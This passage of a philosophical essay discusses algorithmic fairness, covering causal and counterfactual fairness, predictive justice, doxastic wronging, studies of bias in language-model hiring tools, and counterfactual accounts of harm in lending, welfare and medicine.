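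Some defenders of causal tests study the perception of race instead, because a researcher can change what an employer believes. Mossé and colleagues think the same problem arises here, since perceptions of race are tied to perceptions of names and schools. Their solution, causal abstraction, uses two models. The detailed model contains features such as a person's name, education, ancestry and appearance. The simpler one contains race and the outcome. A rule called an alignment translates each detailed description into a race, much as crimson and scarlet both translate to "red".

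The simpler model is a good abstraction if it is causally consistent with the detailed one. To check this, a researcher changes something in the detailed model, such as a name, and translates the result into the terms of the simpler model. The researcher then translates the change itself into a change of race and makes that change in the simpler model. The two results should match. Race and its components never appear in the same model, so neither model breaks the modularity rule. If the alignment is consistent, changing the name on a résumé reveals an effect of race.

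The solution leaves two difficult questions open, as Mossé and colleagues acknowledge. One is what else should change when race or sex does. In the Supreme Court case *Bostock*, an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed his sex but disagreed about what to hold fixed, which is a moral and legal question that no causal model can settle.

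It is also unclear whether race has a consistent effect. Suppose replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by three percentage points, while replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by one. The effect of race then depends on how a researcher combines the two. Mossé and colleagues say it is an open question whether any plausible alignment would be even approximately consistent across settings. Their reply shows that asking whether race caused a decision can be meaningful, but a researcher who answers should say which change they mean.

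### When fairness rules leave everyone worse off

The simplest way to stop race from influencing a decision directly is to withhold it from the model, which researchers call blinding. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) tested this on diabetes screening with American health survey data. Patients typically benefit from screening if their risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. Below that, the inconvenience and cost outweigh the chance of catching the disease early.

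Asian patients have a higher rate of diabetes than White patients of the same age and body mass index. A model that leaves out race estimates a risk of 1.15% for a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient and recommends against screening, although the actual rate among similar patients is close to 2%. It estimates a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old White patient and recommends screening, although the actual rate is 1.3%. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening that would be expected to benefit them, and about 9% of White patients get one that would not. Because there are enough tests for everyone, these errors don't benefit anyone else.

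The harm is smaller than these percentages suggest because, as Coots and colleagues found, most of the people affected are near the cut-off. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also accept that there may be good reasons to exclude race, such as discouraging the belief that racial differences are biological.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) shows a similar problem with sex. The version of COMPAS it examines ignores sex, but about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffend, compared with 65% of men with that score. A court that treats men and women with the same score alike therefore holds women to a stricter standard.

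Counterfactual fairness can be much more restrictive than blinding. Suppose a college knows only applicants' races and test scores, and the highest chance of admission it gives any applicant is 90%. If an applicant with that chance had been of a different race, they could have had a range of scores. Counterfactual fairness requires their average chance across those scores to be 90% too. Since no one has a better chance than 90%, every one of those scores must give exactly a 90% chance. If a change of race could lead to any score, everyone in the other group must have a 90% chance, and the same reasoning then applies to the first group. The college therefore has to admit people by lottery, with the same 90% chance for everyone, whatever their scores.

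If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race has no effect on age, it can admit people by age alone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe this as a largely unintended consequence of the mathematics. The bank avoids a lottery only because every woman loses exactly $10,000. If the loss varied unpredictably from woman to woman, so that any income was possible, the bank would need a lottery too.

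*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* proves more generally that such criteria almost always lead to policies with an alternative that everyone in a broad group would prefer. In the college example, members of an admissions committee disagree about how much diversity is worth, but they all want a diverse class and many graduates. If the committee follows a criterion the theorem covers, such as counterfactual fairness, it could almost always have had more of both with a different policy.

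The proof assumes that committee members rank applicants from the same group in the same order and agree about which applicants are worth admitting at all. It also assumes that applicants' value to the college varies smoothly, with no large cluster of equally valuable people, and that admitting one student does not affect whether another graduates (no interference). "Almost always" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions exist but a typical small change in the population would remove them.

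This is because the best policies use one cut-off for each group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other, so the committee can freely choose only one. The criteria usually impose more conditions than that one choice can satisfy. The theorem does not cover simpler rules such as equal admission rates, which one of the best policies may happen to satisfy.

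These results concern the effects of fairness rules. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to reject a person because of race can accept the proof and keep the rule, since the proof assumes that committee members care only about which students they get. The proof still shows what might be lost by following the rule. It is a bigger problem for people who support counterfactual fairness because they expect it to help disadvantaged groups.

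### Two lending rules

The bank example shows how much the causal criteria and the impact account can differ. Suppose the applicants are half women and half men, and the bank can lend to half of them. A loan adds $10,000 a year to a man's income but only $4,000 to a woman's, because customers discriminate against businesses run by women. Under an equal rule, the bank lends to everyone with a U of at least 0. Under a rule that favours women, it lends to women with a U of at least −15 and men with a U of at least 15.

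| | Men / women who get loans | Average income, men / women | Gap | Counterfactually fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loans | 0% / 0% | $50,000 / $40,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Equal rule | 50% / 50% | $55,000 / $42,000 | $13,000 | Yes |
| Rule that favours women | 20% / 80% | $52,000 / $43,200 | $8,800 | No |

The equal rule is counterfactually fair, but it widens the gap compared with making no loans. Each applicant would have received the same decision if their sex had been different, but the men who borrow gain more than the women who do. The other rule narrows the gap but is not counterfactually fair, because a man with a U of 0 is refused a loan he would have received if he had been a woman.

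Counterfactual fairness tests whether the bank refused the man because of his sex, while the impact account describes how lending affects women's and men's incomes. An auditor who checked only counterfactual fairness would approve the equal rule and miss the customers' discrimination, because it affects income only after the decision. Checking only the income gap would lead the auditor to prefer the second rule and overlook the man's complaint. The second rule also produces less total income, because it moves loans away from the people who gain most from them.

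Even the direction of an effect depends on the baseline. The original bank, which deducted five points from women's scores, lent to 50% of men and 20% of women. With the same benefits from each loan, its rule leads to a gap of $14,200. The equal rule narrows the gap by $1,200 compared with the original rule, but widens it compared with no lending.

### When the causal model is uncertain

All the verdicts about the bank depend on the claim that being a woman lowers pay by $10,000. If the true figure is $6,000, the rule that was meant to be equal, with income cut-offs of $40,000 for women and $50,000 for men, gives loans to 58% of women and 50% of men, and it is no longer counterfactually fair. The bank cannot tell from its files which figure is right if they leave out other causes of the difference in pay.

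Better experiments could measure average effects, but not the effect on each individual. Suppose researchers randomly assign names to loan applications, and a bank approves 50% of those with a man's name and 20% of those with a woman's name. Perhaps 30% of applicants would lose a loan by having a woman's name and nobody would gain one, or perhaps 50% would lose one and 20% would gain one. The experiment gives the same result in both cases, because nobody sees how the bank would have treated the same application under both names. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* makes the general point that claims about individual counterfactuals need assumptions that no experiment can test.

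Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, propose limiting how much authority institutions give to causal claims about fairness. They want analysts to disclose assumptions that could change the result, allow challenges from other defensible models, and accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding. Institutions should then keep their claims and actions proportionate to the evidence. Each fairness claim would come with a Causal Card recording whether the claim is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved.

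Zanna and colleagues illustrate the problem using the Adult dataset, which researchers often use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They applied three automated methods for finding causal structure to the same data. The first found a direct path from sex to salary and several indirect paths through variables such as marital status and working hours. The second also found a direct path from sex, but no path from race. The third could not confirm a path from either, and among the attributes of interest it established only a path from marital status to salary. An analyst who used only the second method might report that race does not affect salary, but the evidence would show only that this method found no path in these data.

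The demonstration does not show that the three models are equally credible, and Zanna and colleagues say experts should use outside knowledge to reject implausible ones. It also does not test whether Causal Cards would change what institutions do. A company might treat "unresolved" as permission to keep using its system unchanged. Zanna and colleagues try to prevent this by insisting that a failure to establish unfairness is not evidence that a system is fair, and that uncertainty about serious discrimination can justify extra precautions.

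## Can an output be unfair if no decision follows from it?

Suppose the bank that deducts five points from women's scores closes its lending business the day after it scores its applicants. The scores are not counterfactually fair, but nobody gains or loses a loan because of them. If they are still unfair to the women, an output can be unfair without having any effects, and the impact account is incomplete. The output-only claim could still hold, at least in the version that counts scores as outputs. But it could not explain how a system might wrong people before producing any output, which the impact account could.

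According to *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, fairness is a matter of how decisions turn out in people's lives, and a prediction model's only purpose is to inform whoever makes the decision. This view gives a reason to think that a score nobody uses cannot be unfair, though it can still be mistaken.

### Predictive justice

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that when a model performs worse for a systematically disadvantaged group, people can have moral grounds to criticise it "independently of its downstream effects". They hold that a model is predictively just only if any improvement in its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups would disproportionately reduce its performance for systematically advantaged ones.

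Suppose the employment office's model misclassifies 30% of women and 20% of men, and an alternative would misclassify 22% of women and 21% of men. The office's model violates the principle, because the alternative would lower women's error rate by eight percentage points and raise men's by only one. If the only alternative lowered women's error rate to 29% and raised men's to 35%, the office's model could satisfy the principle despite the gap. For cases in between, the principle doesn't specify how large an increase in men's errors is acceptable for a given reduction in women's. It also protects only disadvantaged groups, so a model that was needlessly inaccurate for men alone would not violate it.

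Lazar and Stone think a gap is a less serious violation if it comes from an innocent statistical artefact, and a more serious one if it comes from past injustice. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works worse for students with darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the default for cameras. They also think it is worse for a state or a large technology company to endorse a model with such a gap than for an individual to do so.

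They justify the principle partly as a remedy for past injustice and partly as a way to avoid sustaining it. Medical research, censuses and sensors tend to work better for people who are already better off, and each new model that does the same helps to preserve their advantage. A defender of the impact account can accept the second justification because it is about effects, even if they are the combined effects of many models. The remedial justification is harder to accommodate, but it is hard to see how improving a model that nobody uses would remedy anything.

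Lazar and Stone also answer the argument that a prediction model cannot be fair or unfair on its own because everything depends on the cut-off. They propose testing the model at every cut-off that an institution could reasonably choose. If it does worse for women at all of them, no choice of cut-off will solve the problem. They also argue for judging predictions separately because institutions often defend a decision by saying that a prediction supported it, and this defence is circular if the prediction is acceptable only because of the decisions it leads to. Lazar and Stone accept that the justice of outcomes and procedures matters more, but they think predictive justice is the particular responsibility of the people who build and deploy models.

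### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, also thinks that standards of fairness can apply to predictions even if no one uses the predictions, but his standards are much less demanding. He imagines giving each person a coin at random and then sending them at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that number as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to do as well, and this one ignores which room people are in.

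Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels state, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads (the base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| People for whom the predictor says heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
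| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct, among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct, among predictions of tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| Average score, among people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, among people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| All errors | 20% | 40% |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria proposed as requirements of fairness. The predictor violates all of them except calibration, even though the two rooms have the same base rate. It makes more errors in room B because the coins there have a nearly even chance of landing heads or tails, which makes their flips harder to predict.

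The predictor does not treat anyone in room B worse because of their room, so Hedden concludes that unequal error rates do not by themselves make a predictor unfair, though they may be evidence of unfairness. He keeps calibration as a fairness criterion because a score that meant different things in different groups would seem to treat people differently because of their group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lily Hu objects that calibration cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing in every group. Everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfectly accurate score is calibrated for all of them.

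Hedden argues that anyone who says the coin case proves nothing, because a guess about a coin affects nobody, has already conceded that the predictor is fair. He adds that any requirement fairness places on predictions should apply whether or not anyone acts on them. Even if people won or lost money depending on the predictor's guess, it would not be treating them differently because of their room.

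Hedden does not accept the output-only claim either. He thinks that when a fair predictor has unjust results, the unfairness may lie in society, in the decisions people make with it, or in side effects such as harmful stereotypes. The best response may then be to change one of those and leave the predictor alone.

*People are not coins* (2022) objects to the comparison, arguing that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden himself acknowledges that nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and that the room does not affect how a coin lands, whereas race and sex influence people's characteristics and behaviour. He replies that the example would work just as well with real borrowers or defendants if someone assigned them to the two rooms at random. But random assignment removes the connection between group and disadvantage that his critics care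 about. Lazar and Stone agree that the coin predictor is not unjust, but complain that such cases often "remove the features that cause the injustices they are intended to analyse".

Suppose instead that the people in room A are men, those in room B are women, and the numbers are their chances of finding work. The women's scores are close to 50% only because the employment office's form does not ask about childcare. If it did, the office would learn that 12 of every 20 women have a 75% chance and the other eight have a 12.5% chance, just like the men. The error rate for women would fall from 40% to 20%, and the rate for men would stay the same. The old scores are calibrated, so they pass Hedden's only statistical test, but they fail Lazar and Stone's because the office could have made them more accurate for women without making them less accurate for men. An auditor who had only the table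 could not distinguish this case from the one with the coins.

Hedden can accept this, since he claims only that the rejected criteria are not necessary in every possible case. Lazar and Stone, however, find no injustice in the coin case partly because nothing is at stake, and they say it starts to seem more unfair if the game is repeated with benefits and burdens attached. If predictions can be unjust only when something is at stake, the closed bank's scores may not be unjust. Lazar and Stone could reply that the usual stakes of credit scores are what matter, even if nothing depends on these ones. But their theory would then rely on possible effects, making it closer to the impact account than it first appears.

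### Can a prediction wrong someone?

Lazar and Stone relate their theory to doxastic wronging, the idea that a person can wrong someone just by believing something about them. In an example by the philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, a person with a drinking problem has been sober for eight months when a guest at a reception spills wine on the person's sleeve. At home, their spouse smells it and concludes that they have started drinking again. The person may feel that the spouse owes them an apology for the belief itself, whatever the spouse then says or does.

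Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, says that such a wrong is always done to a particular person, and that it lies in what someone believes about that person rather than in the belief's consequences. Basu discusses a doctor who calls a patient "a plant" and tells a medical student to keep the plant watered. The patient probably cannot tell that the doctor thinks of her this way, but in Basu's view the belief still wrongs her.

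Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, argue that a belief wrongs someone only because of something connected with it, such as a failure to look for more evidence. They consider a spouse who smells wine and forms no firm belief, but goes from 10% to 80% confident that their partner is drinking. The partner would have much the same complaint as if the spouse had firmly believed it. Yet the smell is evidence, and it would be odd if people had a moral duty to ignore evidence when deciding how confident to be.

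This objection matters for risk scores, because a score of 0.8 is more like a degree of confidence than a firm belief. In *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, Quanbeck defends doxastic wronging against it by distinguishing belief from confidence. Someone who forms a belief stops inquiring, and in doing so may blame the other person, whereas a rational degree of confidence only reflects the evidence. On this view, an official who reads "high risk" and asks no further questions may wrong a defendant, but a well-supported score does not.

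Crawford's account in *Wronging in Believing* fits predictors better. Crawford thinks a belief can wrong someone when it comes from a principle of inference to which others have strong enough objections. Women have an obvious objection to a rule that deducts five points for being a woman, whether or not the bank ever makes a loan.

Even so, this idea supports Lazar and Stone's principle only in part. Their principle concerns a model's performance across a group, while doxastic wronging concerns one person's beliefs about another. A woman might get an accurate score from a model that performs badly for most women, and it is unclear which belief about her would wrong her. A model also may not believe anything, in which case the people who endorse its predictions would have to be the ones wronging her.

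### A humiliating test without a disparity

In Narayanan's example of automated hiring, applicants may have a complaint before a program predicts anything about them. They might have to answer preset questions on video for a program to assess, or play a game that measures how long they wait before popping an on-screen balloon. These tasks have little obvious connection with any job. In one test, a video-analysis tool called Retorio gave a video a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face.

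Suppose a hiring tool in effect scores applicants at random. Every group then has the same chance of a high score, so an auditor will find no disparity. Narayanan thinks the tool still harms applicants, because it demeans them to perform for a machine and guess what tricks will raise their scores when their livelihood depends on the result.

An applicant suffers this harm while playing the game, and would have suffered it even if the company had lost the recording and never calculated a score, so the harm does not come from the tool's output. People who get the job suffer it too. If the treatment is unfair, the output-only claim is false. The impact account can explain the unfairness if it covers the employer's decision to require the test as well as its decisions about whom to hire.

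A defender of the output-only claim could answer that the test is disrespectful rather than unfair, since everyone who takes it gets the same treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some scholars use "fairness" only for comparisons between people. But Narayanan points to a difference in who has to take such tests. Employers use them mainly for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build them. The usual definitions of fairness miss this difference because they apply to one system at a time.

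A separate question is whether an arbitrary judgement is unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and Hellman think that arbitrariness is not in itself a moral problem but can become one when it excludes people from opportunities on a large scale. Suppose five employers each reject half their applicants at random. If each holds its own lottery, about 3% of the people who apply to all five get no offers. If all five use the same tool, and it gives each person the same arbitrary score every time, 50% get none. The scores are equally arbitrary in both cases, so the difference is how many decisions depend on each score.

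### Demeaning portrayals and denied jobs

Output from language models and search engines can harm the people it describes. Researchers call this representational harm, which includes demeaning a group or erasing its existence. Allocational harm, by contrast, is unfairly denying people resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two studies of representational harm in search engines. Noble found that searches for "Black girls" returned largely pornography, and Sweeney found that searches for a typically Black first name brought up a mention of an arrest 25% more often than searches for a typically white one. The encyclopedia leaves open whether such results are unfair because they reinforce stereotypes, or would be unfair even if they did no harm.

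The two kinds of harm can occur together in hiring. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (*Small Changes, Large Consequences*, 2025) studied a process in which one model retrieves the résumés that best match a job posting and another summarizes them for recruiters. They used 154 job postings and 1,700 résumés, some invented and others from a public collection. They changed the first name on each résumé to suggest a Black or white woman or man, and in some tests added extracurricular activities to match.

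Seshadri and colleagues tested the summaries written by six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and measured qualities such as how positive and how readable they were. Changing the candidate's race made a statistically significant difference in up to 20% of the tests, and changing gender did so in up to 3%. The four retrieval models were much more sensitive. Changing the name on a résumé ranked in the top five for a job removed it from that group 46% of the time on average. In the worst case, a change removed 74% of the selected résumés. The researchers conclude that most of the bias comes from retrieval.

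These percentages are not directly comparable. The 20% is a share of statistical tests, each covering many summaries, although the study's discussion treats it as the share of candidates whom the summaries portray less favourably. Losing a place after a change of name also does not show that a model prefers one group, because replacing a name with another typical of the same race and gender had almost as large an effect. Mistral's retrieval model dropped 73% of its top five when the only change was to replace line breaks with spaces.

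Retrieval still shows some evidence of group bias, but the direction varies between models. Mistral's model dropped 63% of its top-five résumés when a man's name became a woman's, and 28% when a woman's became a man's. The other three models were more sensitive to changes from a woman's name to a man's. Much of what Seshadri and colleagues found is therefore closer to the arbitrary scoring in Narayanan's example than to a consistent preference for one group.

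### Do bias scores predict who gets selected?

Auditors often measure bias by comparing the average scores a model gives to different groups. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested whether such measures predict unequal selection. They had ten language models score résumés for four jobs, then simulated many rounds of hiring in which one candidate from each of eight groups competed for one or two places. They compared each group's bias score with the gap between its selection rate and white men's.

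For résumés, the difference in average scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the selection gap, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. A measure based on ranking had a correlation of 0.86. It pairs each candidate in one group with each candidate in the other, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the model ranks the first group's candidate higher from the share in which it ranks the other candidate higher.

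Suppose four men score 8, 8, 8 and 0, and four women all score 6. Both groups average 6, but if there are three places, men get all of them. The ranking measure detects the men's advantage, because the man scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs of a man and a woman. Lopsided scores like these may explain the result for résumés. When the same models graded essays, their scores were less lopsided, and the difference in averages correlated with the selection gap at 0.89.

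The ranking measure has an advantage in this experiment because the simulated employer also selects people by rank, but it can fail too. Suppose two women score 9 and 5 and two men both score 7. Each group wins two of the four pairs, but if there is only one job, a woman gets it. To know who will be denied a job, an auditor therefore needs the number of jobs as well as the model's scores. Cyberey and colleagues also found that the common measures often rated more unequal models as fairer, so a company relying on them could choose the more unequal one.

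### How alignment changes hiring decisions

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, looked for the stage of training at which models start to take these characteristics into account. A language model first learns from ordinary text. Developers then align it by training it further to follow human norms and preferences. Wang and colleagues gave 29 models invented candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's qualifications, race, gender and any disability. They also compared ten aligned models with their pre-alignment versions.

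| | Human employers, in earlier experiments | Aligned models | Effect of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more positive responses | Selected 13% more often | Advantage grows by 396% |
| Black candidates, compared with white | 32% fewer | 9% more often | Advantage grows by 413% |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% less often | Penalty grows by 152% |

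The percentages in the last column are large partly because the effects started small. The study's figures imply that in the ten pairs, alignment raised women's advantage from about 3% to 13% and the penalty for disability from about 3% to 8%. Alignment also increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%, because the original models' outputs had depended little on anything in the profiles. Relative to qualifications, race and gender therefore gained only a little importance, and disability lost some.

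Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled candidates fare worse because the training data contain less about them. They found that in the safety data used to align Olmo 3, a model with fully public training data, material advocating equality for disabled people was 34% less common than similar material about gender and 40% less common than material about race. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the data and retraining the model.

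No employer acted on these outputs, so nobody lost a job because of them. People who think an output can be unfair by itself may already object that a candidate's race changed the model's answer. On the impact account, the results are a warning about what would happen if employers used the models, and how serious that would be depends partly on how many did. Wang and colleagues note that human discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers, whereas the patterns they found could spread across the labour market. That concern is stronger for gender than for disability, because every aligned model favoured women but not all of them penalised disabled candidates.

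### Is portrayal an effect?

A defender of the impact account can reply that demeaning portrayals affect people. Black women and girls see the search results, and so do people whose opinions of them may change. A recruiter may reject someone because of an unflattering summary. This reply works for most portrayals that anyone sees. But if the defender can always find some effect to explain why an output is unfair, no example could count against the account.

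The account can avoid this problem if its defenders say in advance which effects count. Suppose they count effects on people's feelings, reputations and opportunities. Then suppose a language model writes a contemptuous summary of a Black applicant, and a fault deletes the file before anyone reads it. The summary has none of these effects, so the impact account implies that it was not unfair to the applicant. Anyone who thinks that stereotyping is unfair regardless of harm will disagree. The account could therefore be wrong, even though no experiment can settle whether it is.

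The patient whom the doctor calls a plant is a harder case. Suppose she never finds out, and the doctor's opinion doesn't influence her care. If the opinion still wrongs her, the defender needs a broader list of effects. Enoch and Spectre deny that beliefs in themselves wrong people, but they accept that what others believe about someone may be part of that person's well-being. On this view, the doctor's contempt makes the patient's life go worse even if she never experiences the difference. People can dispute this claim about well-being, so adding it to the list does not make the account empty. But it would apply to the deleted summary only if the model that wrote the summary has opinions.

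The closed bank is similar. If the women later learn about the five-point deduction, they may feel insulted, and the insult can count as an effect under the impact account. If they never learn of it, they could still have a complaint against the people who chose the rule, because those people regarded them as worse borrowers for being women. This complaint is about the bankers' attitude, and the women would have it even if the bank had closed before calculating any scores.

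## Harmed compared with what?

A housing agency turns down a homeless woman's claim for rent support. She is still homeless, and she says the decision harmed her. Whether she is right depends on which account of harm we use. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* sets out three. On the temporal account, people suffer harm if they are worse off than before, so she has suffered none. On the non-comparative account, they suffer harm if they are badly off, so she has. On the counterfactual account, they suffer harm if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been, so we need to know what would have happened to her.

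The impact account makes a counterfactual comparison between the world with a system and the world without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the best-known version, the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an action harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, if nobody had performed it.

This leaves open what would have happened instead. Without its new system, the agency might go back to using officials, buy a different system or close the programme. Richens and colleagues therefore specify a baseline when asking whether a decision caused harm. Drug trials similarly measure a drug's effect against a placebo or another treatment.

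### Four baselines

Suppose the agency receives equal numbers of claims from two groups. Its officials used to refuse 20% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. The new system refuses 20% and 30%, and a rival system would refuse 20% and 25%. In each group, 20% do not qualify for support, so a just agency would refuse exactly those people.

| Baseline | Would get support, group 1 / group 2 | Change in group 2's share under the new system | Gap between groups, baseline → new system |
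|---|---|---|---|
| The officials | 80% / 60% | 10 points higher | 20 → 10 points |
| No programme | 0% / 0% | 70 points higher | 0 → 10 points |
| The rival system | 80% / 75% | 5 points lower | 5 → 10 points |
| What justice requires | 80% / 80% | 10 points lower | 0 → 10 points |

Group 2 does better under the system than it did under the officials, but still worse than group 1. The agency's report that it halved the gap would be true, and so would a critic's reply that the system leaves group 2 worse off than it should be.

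Each baseline suits a different purpose. Comparing the system with the officials shows what changes when the agency adopts it. Comparing it with no programme shows what the programme achieves, but makes almost any refusal look harmless, because the people refused would have got nothing without the programme either. Comparing it with the rival system helps an agency choose what to buy, but the agency needs a standard for deciding which system is the "best available". For example, a third system that refused 15% and 29% would refuse fewer people in total than the rival but leave a wider gap between the two rates.

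The baseline of justice depends on what people are owed. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If Alice is just an acquaintance, the natural baseline is that Bob gets no clubs, so she has failed to benefit him but has not harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the baseline is that he gets the clubs, and keeping them from him is a harm. A claimant who qualifies for rent support by law is like the customer who has paid, because the agency has a duty to provide the support. Information about effects cannot establish that duty.

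### Who loses when the average improves?

Some people in group 2 may be worse off than before, even though the group's refusal rate fell from 40% to 30%. The system might approve a quarter of the people the officials would have refused and change nothing else, so no one is worse off. Or it might approve everyone the officials would have refused and refuse some people they would have approved.

Let h be the share of a group that the officials refuse and s the share that the system refuses. Call it a new refusal when the system refuses someone whom the officials would have approved. The share of new refusals must then lie between

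max(0, s − h) and min(s, 1 − h).

For group 2, h is 40% and s is 30%, so the share lies between 0% and 30%. The two extremes look like this for every 100 people:

| | Fewest new refusals | Most new refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 30 | 0 |
| Only the officials refuse | 10 | 40 |
| Only the system refuses | 0 | 30 |
| Both approve | 60 | 30 |

New approvals exceed new refusals by ten in both columns, and the average shows only this difference. In group 1, where the refusal rate does not change, as many as 20% could be new refusals.

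The agency can find the true number by having the officials and the system decide the same claims separately. Suppose this reveals 5 new refusals and 15 new approvals for every 100 people in group 2. The agency then knows which people got a different decision and, if all that matters is who gets the money, who lost and who gained.

The agency still does not know how the decisions affected people's lives. Suppose it follows the system's decisions, and 2 of the 5 newly refused people lose their homes within a year, as do 2 of the 15 newly approved. The refusals might have caused both evictions among the refused or neither, because nobody can observe whether those people would have kept their homes with the money. The approvals might have prevented up to 13 evictions or none, because the files don't show which evictions the money prevented.

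### Two treatments with the same average effect

Richens and colleagues illustrate harm to individuals with a disease from which half of all patients recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Under both treatments 80% of patients survive, so an evaluator who looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer either. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

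Their measure makes this preference precise. Let a be the action, x what is known about the person, y the outcome and ā the baseline action, and let U be how good the result is for the person. Then

harm = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum covers every outcome y* the person might have had under the baseline. For each one, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if they would have been no better off, and weights it by its probability given what actually happened. Benefit is the same calculation in the other direction. The expected benefit minus the expected harm always equals the average effect on U.

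If U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and no treatment is the baseline, the results are:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |

The average effect is 30 percentage points for each treatment, but only treatment 2 does any harm.

The harm figures depend on knowing how the treatments work. A trial would show that 50% survive untreated and 80% survive with either treatment. By the same reasoning as for the refusals, the harm from each treatment could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Richens and colleagues get 10% for treatment 2 by assuming that the allergy is equally common among patients who would recover untreated and those who would not.

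The figures also depend on the baseline. Richens and colleagues criticise a rival definition, by Beckers and others, that effectively compares each action with the best one available for that person. In this example, 16% of patients die after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2, so treatment 1 counts as harmful too. The same share die after treatment 2 but would have survived treatment 1, so the definition makes the treatments equally harmful and removes the difference that doctors care about.

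### Can experiments show whom a treatment harms?

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so statisticians disagree about whether doctors should base decisions on comparisons between those two outcomes. The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl consider such comparisons "vital for effective decision-making policies". *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) contrasts two definitions. Counterfactual harm occurs when a treatment leaves a patient worse off than the same patient would have been without it. Interventionist harm occurs when, for patients with the same known characteristics, the expected result is worse with the treatment than without it. An experiment could in principle measure interventionist harm.

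Mueller and Pearl support their view with a hypothetical treatment for a deadly disease. In a trial, the treatment lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points. But when they combine the trial with records of men who chose for themselves whether to take it, they find that the treatment would kill 21% of men, all of whom would have lived without it. They conclude that only a counterfactual analysis reveals the danger.

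In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud reply that Mueller and Pearl used the records in one analysis and not in the other. The records show which treatment each man wanted, and this matters a great deal:

| | Share of men | Die if treated | Die if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose treatment | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Would turn it down | 30% | 100% | 30% |
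| All men | 100% | 51% | 79% |

The trial gives the bottom row, and we can work out the rest from the records. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose treatment, and 30% of these die. If 100 men were treated, 51 would die, and 21 of those deaths would be among the men who choose treatment. The other 30 deaths must be among the 30 men who would turn it down, so all of them would die if treated. Without treatment, only nine of the 30 would die. The difference is 21 men in every 100, the figure that Mueller and Pearl found.

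But this harm is also an average effect in a group that doctors can identify. Treatment raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would turn it down. An experimenter could measure this by asking men whether they wanted treatment before randomly assigning them to receive it or not. The interventionist analysis therefore detects the harm and shows whom not to treat.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two approaches always agree about whether the data reveal harm, given these assumptions:

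1. People who receive a treatment have the same results, on average, as they would have had if someone had assigned it to them.
2. Chance decides who gets the treatment in the trial.
3. Outside the trial, everyone gets the treatment they intended to take.
4. People inside and outside the trial have the same mix of intentions and potential outcomes.

The proof covers one treatment compared with no treatment, and an outcome with two possible values. Anyone who uses the result to treat future patients must also assume that those patients resemble the past ones.

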